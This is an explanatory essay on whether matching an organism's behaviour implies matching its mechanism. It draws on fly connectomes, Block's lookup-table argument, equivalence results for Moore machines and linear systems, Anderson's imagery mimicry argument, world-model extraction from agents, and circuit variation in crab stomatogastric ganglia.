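# Does matching an organism's behaviour imply matching its internal mechanisms?

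## What it means to share a behaviour or a mechanism

Behavioural fit is how closely a model's outputs match those of the system it models, over a stated set of situations. A system's mechanism is its internal parts, what each part does, and how they interact to produce its behaviour. Researchers who study animals, people or AI systems usually have far better data on behaviour than on mechanism, so they are often tempted to infer that a model that acts like the system probably works like it too. Philosophers of mind have debated this inference for decades. It has become a practical question in the study of the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, because researchers can now train simulated flies to copy the movements of real ones and have maps of nearly all the neurons in a real fly's nervous system.

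Two simulated flies could walk alike even though different mechanisms coordinate their legs. Both use the tripod gait common in insects, in which three legs swing forward while the other three stand. In the first, the clock fly, a central rhythm sets when each leg swings. The second, the relay fly, has no central rhythm, and each leg swings when sensors in the neighbouring legs signal that those legs have taken the weight. On flat ground, an observer could not tell the two flies apart.

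That depends on what "alike" means. The weakest claim is that the flies produce the same outputs. A stronger claim is that they follow the same algorithm, meaning they carry out the same steps on the same kind of internal information. The strongest is that the same physical parts play the same roles in both. The clock fly and the relay fly share only their outputs. Two clock flies could also share an algorithm but differ in their parts, if one keeps time with cells that fire rhythmically on their own and the other with two groups of neurons that take turns inhibiting each other.

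### Levels of equivalence

In the best-known version of this division, the vision scientist David Marr split a theory of cognition into three levels: what a system computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical system that carries out the algorithm. Varma (2014) describes parallel schemes by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn and others in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*. Matching a system at Marr's top level already requires more than matching recorded data, because a computation covers every input the system could receive, while a recording covers only those that occurred.

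Pylyshyn distinguishes weak from strong equivalence. In an archived University of Southampton discussion, *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a contributor explained that weakly equivalent systems match in input and output, while strongly equivalent systems run the same program. Strong equivalence does not require the same physiology, since one program can run on very different hardware.

People who want to copy whole brains need a stricter standard. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. It calls a model an emulation if the same chain of causes produces those outputs in the model as in the original, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Its example is a language model trained on one person's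 diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

We can't say whether two systems share a mechanism until we choose the level of detail at which to compare them, and a careless choice makes the answer trivial. At a coarse enough level, all walking flies share a mechanism because they all turn sensory signals into leg movements, while at a fine enough level no two flies do, because no two have identical neurons.

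### A lookup table that talks like a person

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the limiting case of systems that behave alike but work differently inside. Block argued against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first put the idea in its strongest form, that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that no judge happens to make.

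Block then described a machine that passes the test. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is vast but finite. A very large team of programmers lists every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by working out what one particular person would say at each turn. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, and the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. The programmers did all the thinking before the conversation started, and Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

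The argument also applies to behaviour other than typing. Suppose an animal's eyes deliver pictures made of a fixed number of black or white dots. Then only finitely many sequences of pictures can reach it in a given time, and the same is true of its other senses if they also work in discrete steps. Programmers could in principle list a response to each sequence in a table. A fly controlled by such a table would walk, groom and escape as a real fly does, but without a clock or a relay inside it.

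One objection is that Block merely stipulated a new meaning for "intelligent", since people normally apply the word by looking at performance. Block answered with a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but anyone who learns of the trick stops crediting the player with the brilliance, so the ordinary concept already allows performance to mislead. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's argument on other grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This dispute is about what intelligence consists in. The question of mechanism requires only the weaker premise that searching a list differs from whatever brains do, which the objection does not challenge.

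Block also argued that intelligence does not require human psychological mechanisms. He imagined Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and enjoy human films, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from human ones. Denying that they are intelligent, he wrote, would be "crude human chauvinism". A system can therefore share an ability with people without sharing the mechanisms that produce it.

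A full table is also physically impossible. If a fly had just ten on-off sensors, each read a hundred times a second, one second of input could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe holds roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any table small enough to build would leave out nearly every situation, and testing it in those situations would expose it. A similar limitation appeared in 2026, when hobbyists posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games, including the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the maker of the Beat Saber player acknowledged it was overtrained on a single music track and did not generalise to others. It also made little use of its visual input. A viewer could therefore learn very little from its behavioural fit on that one track.

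Behaviour can therefore count against a mechanism, especially when the situations are varied and the system has limited room to store answers. But behaviour alone cannot identify the mechanism, and formal results show how far that limit extends. In any particular case, it remains an open question which mechanisms the behaviour rules out and what further evidence would rule out more.

### Agents trained to copy

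Behaviour cloning is one of two common ways to make an agent copy an animal. It uses supervised learning to train the agent to output the action that the recorded animal took in each situation. The data are pairs of a situation *s* and an action *a*, and training adjusts the agent's internal numbers until its output for *s* is close to *a*, for instance by reducing the average squared difference between them. The method requires recorded actions, so a video of a fly is not enough, because it shows where the legs went but not which commands the muscles received.

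Motion imitation avoids that problem. It uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to train an agent to make a simulated body follow recorded movements. At each moment the reward might be exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the simulated pose and the recorded one. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The agent has to learn for itself which commands make the body follow the recording.

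A behaviour-copying agent is any agent trained in either of these ways. In their basic form, both methods score only the agent's output. If a clock and a relay follow the recording equally well, the score does not favour either one.

The agent's controller is usually an artificial neural network, often a recurrent one. In a recurrent network the units feed back onto one another, so that activity now depends on activity a moment ago, and the network can hold a memory or keep up a rhythm. A standard way to write the activity *v* of unit *i* is

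τᵢ d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = −*v*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *f*(*v*ⱼ) + *b*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, and *f* turns a unit's activity into the signal it sends. The baseline *b* sets how easily the unit becomes active, *x* is external input, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the unit responds. In an ordinary behaviour-copying agent, training can set the connection strengths to any values.

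### What a connectome records and omits

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. A synapse is a contact point where one neuron signals to another. To make a connectome, researchers slice or mill a preserved nervous system into extremely thin layers and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from layer to layer, and people spend years correcting its errors.

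Three maps of the adult fly matter most. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, presented FlyWire, a map of one female's brain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) introduced BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord). The nerve cord is the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord and contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings, so a map that includes it lets researchers trace a signal from the eye to the leg. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male. The final version of that paper appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the male map the largest brain map to date by number of neurons.

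| | FlyWire | BANC | Male central nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | one female | one female | one male |
| Coverage | brain | brain and nerve cord | brain and nerve cord |
| Neurons | 139,255 | 155,916, some only roughly corrected | 166,691 |
| Synapses with an identified neuron on both sides | 54.5 million of about 130 million | 18% | 40%, or about 125 million |
| Human correction | 33 person-years | 38.6 person-years | 44 person-years |

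The low percentages are a smaller problem than they seem. Most of the unassigned synapses in FlyWire sit on fine twigs that the software failed to attach to a neuron, and Dorkenwald and colleagues found that the map still includes nearly all connections of more than nine synapses. The map is least reliable for weak connections.

Comparing maps also shows what "the same parts" can mean in real flies. Where FlyWire overlaps with an earlier map of another female, the number of cells of each type and the strong connections are mostly the same. But the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning smells, vary a good deal. Berg and colleagues treat the cell type as the basic unit that brains have in common. They sorted the male's neurons into 11,691 types. They also compared male and female brains and found 7,205 types with the same form in both sexes, 114 that differ in form,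 and 331 that only one sex has. So a claim that a model shares a fly's mechanism is most sensibly understood as a claim about cell types.

A connectome-constrained model is a network that takes its connections from a connectome, while the modeller assumes or trains the unmeasured quantities. In the equation above, each strength *w*ᵢⱼ becomes the product of the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, a sign for excitation or inhibition, and the strength of a single synapse. The number of synapses comes from the connectome. Modellers infer the sign from the neurotransmitter each neuron releases, which software predicts from the images. They generally take acetylcholine to be excitatory and GABA and glutamate to be inhibitory.

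The fly wiring diagram doesn't record the strength of individual synapses. Modellers who build simulations on it assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its synapse count, either across the whole brain or within each pair of cell types. Yet Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. FlyWire contains about 2.7 million connections of five or more synapses, so a modeller who let the strength per synapse vary freely between these connections would have to find about 2.7 million values.

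The maps also lack the neurons' excitability and time constants, *b* and τ in the equation. These depend partly on which ion channels a neuron has and where they are, and electron microscopy shows little of that, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain. The three fly maps also omit gap junctions (electrical synapses), through which current passes directly from cell to cell, because the images are too coarse to identify them. Gap junctions would add a term to the equation proportional to *v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ.

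Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, are even harder to determine from the maps. They change how neurons respond, so one circuit can behave differently in a hungry fly and a fed one. The maps include predictions of which neurons release some of these chemicals, but they do not show how much is present at a given moment and give little information about which cells carry the receptors.

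A connectome leaves so much of a model unspecified that the model can behave like a fly for reasons that have little to do with the fly's wiring. Mineault found that some of the 2026 demonstrations used a very flexible controller trained on top of the connectome, which made the connectome "beside the point". Researchers have even used a worm's wiring to make a simulated fly's body walk.

Perturbing a system can answer questions that its wiring alone cannot. A perturbation is a deliberate change inside the system, such as silencing a neuron, made to see how its behaviour changes. In living flies, researchers often use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a flash can switch them on or off. The BANC team used the wiring to compute about 24 billion scores for how strongly one neuron might influence another, and warned that the scores are "no substitute for experiments".

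The two walking flies show why. Silencing the load sensors in the legs makes the relay fly lose its gait, while the clock fly keeps its rhythm. Silencing the cells that generate the rhythm stops the clock fly. The table-driven fly has neither kind of part. If one line is deleted from its list, it goes wrong after one exact history of sensations and walks normally after every other.

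## What observed behaviour can and cannot determine

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a sealed machine by sending it any inputs they chose and recording its outputs. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from its current state to the next, and each state produces a fixed output.

Suppose the machine is a box with one button and a lamp. One such box has two states, lamp on and lamp off, and every press switches between them. Another cycles through four states, with the lamp on in the first and third and off in the second and fourth. Both lamps alternate with each press, so an experimenter can't tell the boxes apart by pressing the button. In the four-state box, no experiment can distinguish the first state from the third, or the second from the fourth, and merging each pair gives the two-state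 box. Moore showed that merging all indistinguishable states leaves a smallest machine. If the machine can get from any state to any other, the smallest machine is unique apart from the names of its states. An experimenter can therefore use behaviour to identify the smallest machine that would produce it, but not to determine whether the real machine is larger.

Even identifying the smallest machine requires some limit on size. A box with enough states to count presses could alternate its lamp a million times and then stop changing. Moore proved that for any finite experiment, a different machine would give the same results but behave differently in some further experiment. But suppose the experimenter knows that the box has at most ten states. If the lamp alternates through ten presses, the box has been in eleven states in a row, counting the one it started in, so at least two of them must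 be the same. The box repeats itself from then on, so the lamp will alternate forever.

### Two circuits with the same behaviour

A similar ambiguity affects models of neurons, whose activity varies continuously. The simplest are linear systems, in which the effects of separate inputs add up. Engineers write them as

x′ = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx

Here x lists the activity of the internal units, u is the input and y is the output. The matrix A describes how the units affect themselves and each other, B how strongly the input drives each unit, and C how much each unit contributes to the output. The symbol x′ is the rate of change of x or, in a discrete-time model, the next value of x.

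A matrix T is invertible if another matrix, T⁻¹, can undo its effect. For any such T, replacing A with TAT⁻¹, B with TB and C with CT⁻¹ gives a new system with the same output as the old one for every input, provided both start at rest. This is because each T⁻¹ cancels the T next to it. After one step, for instance, the response to a pulse is CT⁻¹ · TAT⁻¹ · TB, which equals CAB. The new matrices might only redescribe the same system, but an engineer could also build both versions as separate systems with different connections.

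For example, these two systems move in discrete steps:

- System 1: A = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.2]], B = (1, 1), C = (1, 1)
- System 2: A = [[0.5, −0.3], [0, 0.2]], B = (2, 1), C = (1, 0)

System 1 has two units that don't affect each other. At each step, unit 1 keeps half of its activity and unit 2 keeps a fifth. A pulse of input adds 1 to each, and the output is their sum. In system 2, the output is unit 1's activity alone. A pulse adds 2 to unit 1 and 1 to unit 2. The units keep the same fractions of their activity as in system 1, but unit 2 also inhibits unit 1, reducing its activity at each step by 0.3 times unit 2's activity.

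After one pulse, the units of system 1 have activities (1, 1), then (0.5, 0.2), then (0.25, 0.04), which add up to outputs of 2, 0.7 and 0.29. In system 2 the activities are (2, 1), then (0.7, 0.2), then (0.29, 0.04). The output is the first number in each pair, so it is again 2, 0.7 and 0.29. The outputs match forever, because T = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] turns the first system into the second. They also match for every other input, since any input is a series of pulses of different sizes.

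Holding unit 2 at zero separates the two systems at once.

| Step | Either system, intact | System 1, unit 2 silenced | System 2, unit 2 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Silencing unit 2 weakens every response of system 1, but in system 2 it removes the inhibition, which strengthens the later responses and leaves the first unchanged. Silencing neurons in real flies can test models in the same way if the experimenter knows which neurons a model's units represent.

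For linear systems, mathematicians know exactly how far the ambiguity extends. If two systems have the same input-output behaviour and both use the fewest possible internal variables, exactly one T converts one into the other (surveyed in De Schutter, 2000, *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*). Some internal properties are the same for every T. In this example, the output is always the sum of a part that halves at each step and a part that shrinks to a fifth. An observer with perfect data could discover those two rates and that at least two units are needed, but not whether one unit inhibits the other.

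Larger systems can also contain parts that never affect the output. For example, a unit might receive input but send no signals, or be able to drive the output but never receive any input. Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that input-output data determine only the part of a linear system that inputs can reach and outputs can reveal. De Schutter points out that a hidden part may even be unstable, so its activity could grow without limit while the output looked normal. Kalman asked which of the possibly very many systems that fit the data "is the actual system that we are dealing with", which input-output data cannot determine.

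Real neurons are not linear, so these trade-offs do not apply to them exactly. But Moore's argument and the possibility of hidden parts do not depend on linearity.

### Limited data and assumptions of simplicity

Real observers don't have the perfect data these results assume. If someone records only the three values 2, 0.7 and 0.29, a third two-unit system also fits. Its output has one part that shrinks to 0.38 of its size at each step, and another that shrinks equally fast but changes sign each time. The fourth value is about 0.10 in this system and 0.13 in the first two. An observer who knew that there were only two units could use a precise fourth measurement to tell the third system from the first two. If measurements are accurate only to within 0.05, recording one pulse for longer would not help, because the two predictions never differ by that much.

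A narrow range of inputs causes a different problem. When system 1 receives a constant input of 1, its output settles at 3.25. A system with a single unit that keeps half of its activity, and whose output is 1.625 times that activity, also settles at 3.25. An observer who measures only the settled output will never discover that system 1 has a second unit, however many measurements they take. A single pulse would reveal the difference, because the first response is 2 in system 1 and 1.625 in the other. A recording of a fly walking steadily on flat ground has the same weakness, and the fly's response to a sudden bump could reveal more than another hour of steady walking.

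Even varied inputs cannot remove every ambiguity. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when someone types in those numbers, so it seems to repeat its input. Given 6, however, it returns 126, which rules out that guess. An observer might now suppose that the program computes (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*, since the product is zero for the first five numbers, and further inputs bear this out. The programmer then explains that the program actually adds 2*n* − *n* at the end instead of *n*. No input could have revealed the difference, because the two programs always give the same output. Flanagan suggested accepting both as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that they go through different internal steps, so at most one can be a true account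 of how this computer works.

In this example, most people would have wrongly chosen the program without the pointless subtraction. Still, preferring simplicity can greatly reduce the ambiguity. Assuming that a linear system has as few units as possible rules out all the hidden parts, and assuming that it also has as few connections as possible would favour system 1 over system 2. But these assumptions help only if the real system is simple in the way the observer assumes. A fly's nervous system is not the smallest one that could make a fly walk, because the fly also has to eat, court and escape. Neurons that seem redundant in one behaviour may be essential in another.

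### Anderson's mimicry argument

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they debated what happens in the mind when someone pictures an object. Some thought the mind stores something like a picture, with information laid out in space. Others thought it stores propositions, which are abstract statements such as "this line meets that one at a right angle". John Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour could not settle the question. A theory of representation predicts nothing until someone adds the processes that use the representation, he observed, and a change in the processes can compensate for a change in the representation.

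The proof divides thinking into three stages. A person encodes a stimulus into an internal representation, transforms that representation, perhaps many times, and decodes the result into a response. Call these processes E, P and D. Now suppose a rule *f* translates every representation in one theory into a representation in another, without losing any distinctions, so that *f*⁻¹ can translate it back. The second theory can then use the processes

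E\* = *f*E,  P\* = *f*P*f*⁻¹,  D\* = D*f*⁻¹

and it will give the same response to every stimulus. These formulas have the same form as the ones for linear systems, with E, P and D in place of B, A and C, and *f* in place of T.

Anderson analysed an experiment in which the psychologists Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, people hold a grid of filled and empty squares in mind, rotate it in small steps until the letter is upright, and compare it with a stored grid. In the propositional theory, they hold a list of the letter's lines, lengths and angles, including the tilt of the whole letter, and change only that tilt slightly at each step. In both theories a more tilted letter needs more steps, so they can predict the same reaction times as well as the same answers.

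One could object that the mimic still uses a picture, because P\*, read literally, means translating the propositions back into a picture, rotating it, and translating it into propositions again. Anderson conceded that this would be a good reason to reject the propositional theory if no simpler mimic existed. The proof guarantees only that some mimic exists, but in the letter experiment there is a much simpler one, which only needs to change a single angle.

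Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, disputed Anderson's assumption that an invertible rule connects the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. If one theory discards information that another keeps, nothing can translate the poorer representation back into the richer one. Anderson had made the preservation of distinctions a condition of the proof, so the objection leaves the theorem intact and questions whether actual theories of imagery meet that condition. It also shows how behaviour can rule out a theory, since a theory in which memory of a letter omits its orientation cannot explain someone later reporting how the letter was tilted.

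Pylyshyn, who distinguished weak from strong equivalence, looked for evidence about the steps between input and output. According to Buller, Pylyshyn thought the main source was "relative complexity evidence", such as differences in how long people take to solve different problems. Two algorithms that give the same answers may need extra steps on different problems, and those steps should take more time.

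Reaction times can help distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same answers. In a 1966 experiment described by Buller, the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. Their reaction times rose in proportion to the length of the list, which suggests that they checked the digits one by one. The digit's position in the list made no difference, so they seem to have checked the whole list every time. If they had stopped on finding a match, they would have given the same answers but responded faster to digits near the start of the list.

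This inference depends on assumptions about what takes time. People might instead compare all the digits at once, but more slowly when there are more of them, which could produce the same pattern. Anderson cited work by the psychologist James Townsend on this ambiguity as another case where we cannot use behaviour to decide between theories. Buller argues that reaction times can help us choose between algorithms only if each type of computational step corresponds to a type of brain state. Otherwise the same step might take ten milliseconds on one occasion and fifty on another, and the number of steps would not predict how long a task takes. As *place of time in cognition* (2020) points out, many models have no parameters for time, so we cannot test them against reaction times.

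Errors can provide evidence in a similar way. Someone who adds 6 and 7 by counting up will sometimes lose count and answer 12 or 14, while someone who recalls the answer from a memorised table might give the answer to a neighbouring sum. If both were always right, their answers would not reveal this difference in method. But errors and reaction times are still behaviour, and Anderson's mimic can reproduce them too, because it goes through a matching sequence of states. They are most useful for narrowing down the possible mechanisms when researchers have independent reasons to restrict which processes a theory may use.

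Anderson considered where such restrictions might come from. Physiology was the obvious source, but in 1978 nobody had found anything like direct evidence of pictures or propositions in the brain. Efficiency was another possibility. Cooper had found that people took no longer to match more complex shapes, whereas the results for verbal material suggested that complexity did slow them down. A theory with one kind of representation for both could explain this only by supposing that the mind processes verbal material more slowly than it could, which Anderson called "outrageously inefficient". But Sternberg's subjects apparently kept searching after they had found the digit, so efficiency is an uncertain guide to what minds do. Efficiency also conflicted with simplicity, since Anderson thought that the simplest theory would have a single code for all information but that an efficient mind would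 have separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information.

Anderson still thought modelling was worthwhile. Many models predict different behaviour, so observations can rule some of them out, and ruling out one model also rules out every model equivalent to it. Anderson thought that no model at the time could account for all the findings on imagery, and that building one that did would be more useful than trying to settle whether images are pictures or propositions.

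### Recovering a model of the world from behaviour

An agent's behaviour is sometimes enough to establish a lot about what it contains. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, and shows how to extract that model from the agent's choices alone.

A "world model" here means the probabilities that the environment will move from each state *s* to each possible next state *s*′ after each action *a*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

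The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state, the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent chooses actions based on its goal and what has happened so far, and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and can include alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

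To extract a probability, the experimenter gives the agent a task that works like a bet. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the experimenter wants to recover that figure. The agent must pull the lever 100 times, returning to it after each attempt. It must also commit to predicting either that the door will open at most *r* times or that it will open more than *r* times, and it succeeds if its prediction comes true. The agent's actions show which prediction it has chosen. When *r* is small, a competent agent bets on more than *r* openings. As the experimenter raises *r*, an ideal agent switches to "at most *r*" at 70, the median number of openings, which reveals the probability. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so its choices place the probability within a range.

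If P is the true probability, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, *n* is 101 and the agent performs as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent achieves half the best possible success rate, the bound rises only to 0.10. An agent that can handle long sequences of sub-goals must therefore contain a good model even if it often fails. Rare events are an exception. With the same *n* and the same optimal performance, the bound for an event with probability 0.01 is about 0.014, so the agent need not distinguish the event from one that never happens.

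Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A 2026 follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to less general agents and to agents that cannot see the whole state or that act partly at random.

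The theorem does not cover every capable agent. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can extract useful estimates of the probabilities from an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, which does not require knowing how likely it is to work. The theorem also does not apply to a simulated fly that has learned only to copy recorded walking, because the fly has not shown that it can pursue a range of goals.

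Even where the theorem applies, it identifies information that the agent's behaviour requires but doesn't determine the mechanism that stores and uses it. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. One agent might imagine the consequences of each action before choosing. Another might use a vast table, like Block's, that lists a good action for every goal and history. If both make the same choices, the method extracts the same model from both.

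If two features of the environment always change together, the probabilities in the extracted model may not show which causes the other. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could achieve its goals without knowing this, but would need to know it to adapt to some changes in the environment.

### Inferring goals from actions

The extraction method works because the experimenter chooses the agent's goals. Researchers cannot give a fly an either-or goal, so they usually have to infer both what it is trying to do and what it knows from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's goals from its actions, usually using a known model of the environment. These methods also need an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goals.

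In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how much depends on that assumption. They treated behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into actions. Many pairs of goals and planners produce the same behaviour. A fly that walks towards vinegar might want vinegar and be good at getting it. It might want to avoid vinegar and be so consistently bad at this that it always ends up there. Or it might have no goal and follow a rule that takes it towards the smell. More observations of the same fly cannot separate these explanations, because each can fit everything the fly does.

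Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour can be explained about as simply as possible by assuming a perfectly rational planner, a perfectly anti-rational one or one that ignores goals. A realistic account of a person, with reasonable goals and particular biases and mistakes, is likely to be more complicated, so a preference for simplicity may favour the wrong explanation. They concluded that inferring a person's goals from behaviour requires further assumptions about which actions count as mistakes, and that these assumptions cannot come from the behaviour alone.

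## Animals that behave alike: different circuits and shared dynamics

Many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, but evolution and development might still give every animal of a species nearly the same mechanism. When different internal arrangements produce the same behaviour, biologists call it degeneracy. Much of the evidence for degeneracy comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, where a very small circuit produces a rhythm that researchers can measure precisely.

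The circuit sits in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles and keeps working in a dish. Its pyloric rhythm has three phases. First, a pacemaker group of one anterior burster neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons fires a burst of electrical spikes. The single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fires next, followed by five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. All the chemical synapses between these cells are inhibitory. The pacemaker silences the LP and PY neurons, and when the inhibition ends, the LP neuron rebounds sooner than the PY neurons.

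### Twenty million simulated circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model cells, one each for the pacemaker, the LP neuron and the PY neurons. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. The versions differed in their ion channels, the pores that let current through a neuron's membrane and determine how it responds to input. Seven synapses linked the cells. Four of them could take any of five strengths and three could take any of six, from zero up to a strength that almost fixed the receiving cell's voltage. The number of possible circuits was therefore

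(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 20,250,000

Prinz and colleagues simulated all the circuits, and about 4 million (20%) produced bursts in the right order. They then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the period and the length of each burst, were all within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. In total, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of those simulated.

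Requiring realistic behaviour ruled out nearly 98% of the circuits, but the remaining ones had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak. It is also weak in real animals, so in this case one could correctly predict a fact about the mechanism from the behaviour.

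Prinz and colleagues checked whether the variety arose only because their test was too lenient. The test had accepted periods from about 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and, for each, collected the other circuits that came within 10% of it on all 15 features. Most synapses still covered their full range within each of the resulting groups, which contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits. The choice of pacemaker cell was more restricted, because the pacemaker's own period largely sets the circuit's period.

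The simulations also showed that circuits with identical synaptic strengths could generate very different rhythms if their cells had different channels. A connectome would therefore not show which of these circuits produced the pyloric rhythm, even if it included the exact strength of every synapse.

Whether the successful circuits have different mechanisms depends on how much detail the description includes. Many may work in the same general way, with a pacemaker inhibiting two followers that rebound at different speeds. But they differ in how much each channel and synapse contributes, and some lack a synapse that others have.

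A simulation can only show that such circuits would work. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models could establish how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues themselves noted that a real circuit has to produce different rhythms under different neuromodulators. Many of the 452,516 circuits might be unable to do this.

### Variation between real crabs

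In real crabs, each burst of the rhythm started and ended at a similar point in the cycle from animal to animal, as Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009) found in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*. Even the most variable event, the start of the PY burst, had a standard deviation of only 5% of a cycle. The rhythm's period is less constant, varying two- to threefold between lobsters at the same temperature, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*.

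The circuit's components vary more than its output. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the quantities that matter to the circuit. According to a talk abstract from the University of Oxford, the quantities that vary between animals include the strength of a given synapse, the density of many membrane currents, and the number of messenger RNA copies from which cells make ion channels.

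*Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* describes measurements of the messenger RNA for one channel in both PD neurons of each crab. The level differed three- to fourfold between crabs, but the two neurons of the same crab closely matched. Imprecise measurement could also produce a wide range between crabs, but it would have made the two neurons of the same crab differ too.

Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, measured the currents in the LP neuron and the shape of the synaptic input it receives. Several features of that input were correlated with when LP fired. The team then blocked most of the real input with a drug and injected about 80 artificial versions. Changing the correlated features had little effect on when LP fired. The features with the most influence were those that varied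 least between crabs, so someone looking only for correlations would have picked the wrong ones.

It is also unclear how much of the variation a circuit needs. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* found that a model of the leech's heart motor neurons could reproduce the timing of each of six leeches with one set of channel strengths, provided the synaptic strengths were close to those measured in each animal. But other sets of channel strengths worked too, so one could not tell from the leeches' output which set they had.

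### Heat and acid expose hidden differences

If crabs produce the same rhythm with different parts, a disturbance that affects all the parts should make their rhythms diverge. Temperature is a convenient disturbance because it changes how every ion channel works, some more than others. In the sea, *Cancer borealis* crabs experience temperatures from about 8 to 24°C.

Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the pacemakers of 14 crabs by blocking their input from the rest of the circuit, then warmed them from 11 to 31°C. Up to 19°C, the pacemakers sped up without becoming noticeably more variable. At higher temperatures, three kept speeding up all the way to 31°C, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped.

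The pacemakers also stopped in different ways. In some, the oscillation shrank gradually until it disappeared, while in others it stopped abruptly. One pacemaker, held at 35°C, repeatedly switched between full oscillation and silence. Rinberg and colleagues reproduced both kinds of failure in a simple model by changing its parameters. Versions of the model that behaved almost identically at 11°C behaved very differently when hot, and their parameters at 11°C determined how they failed.

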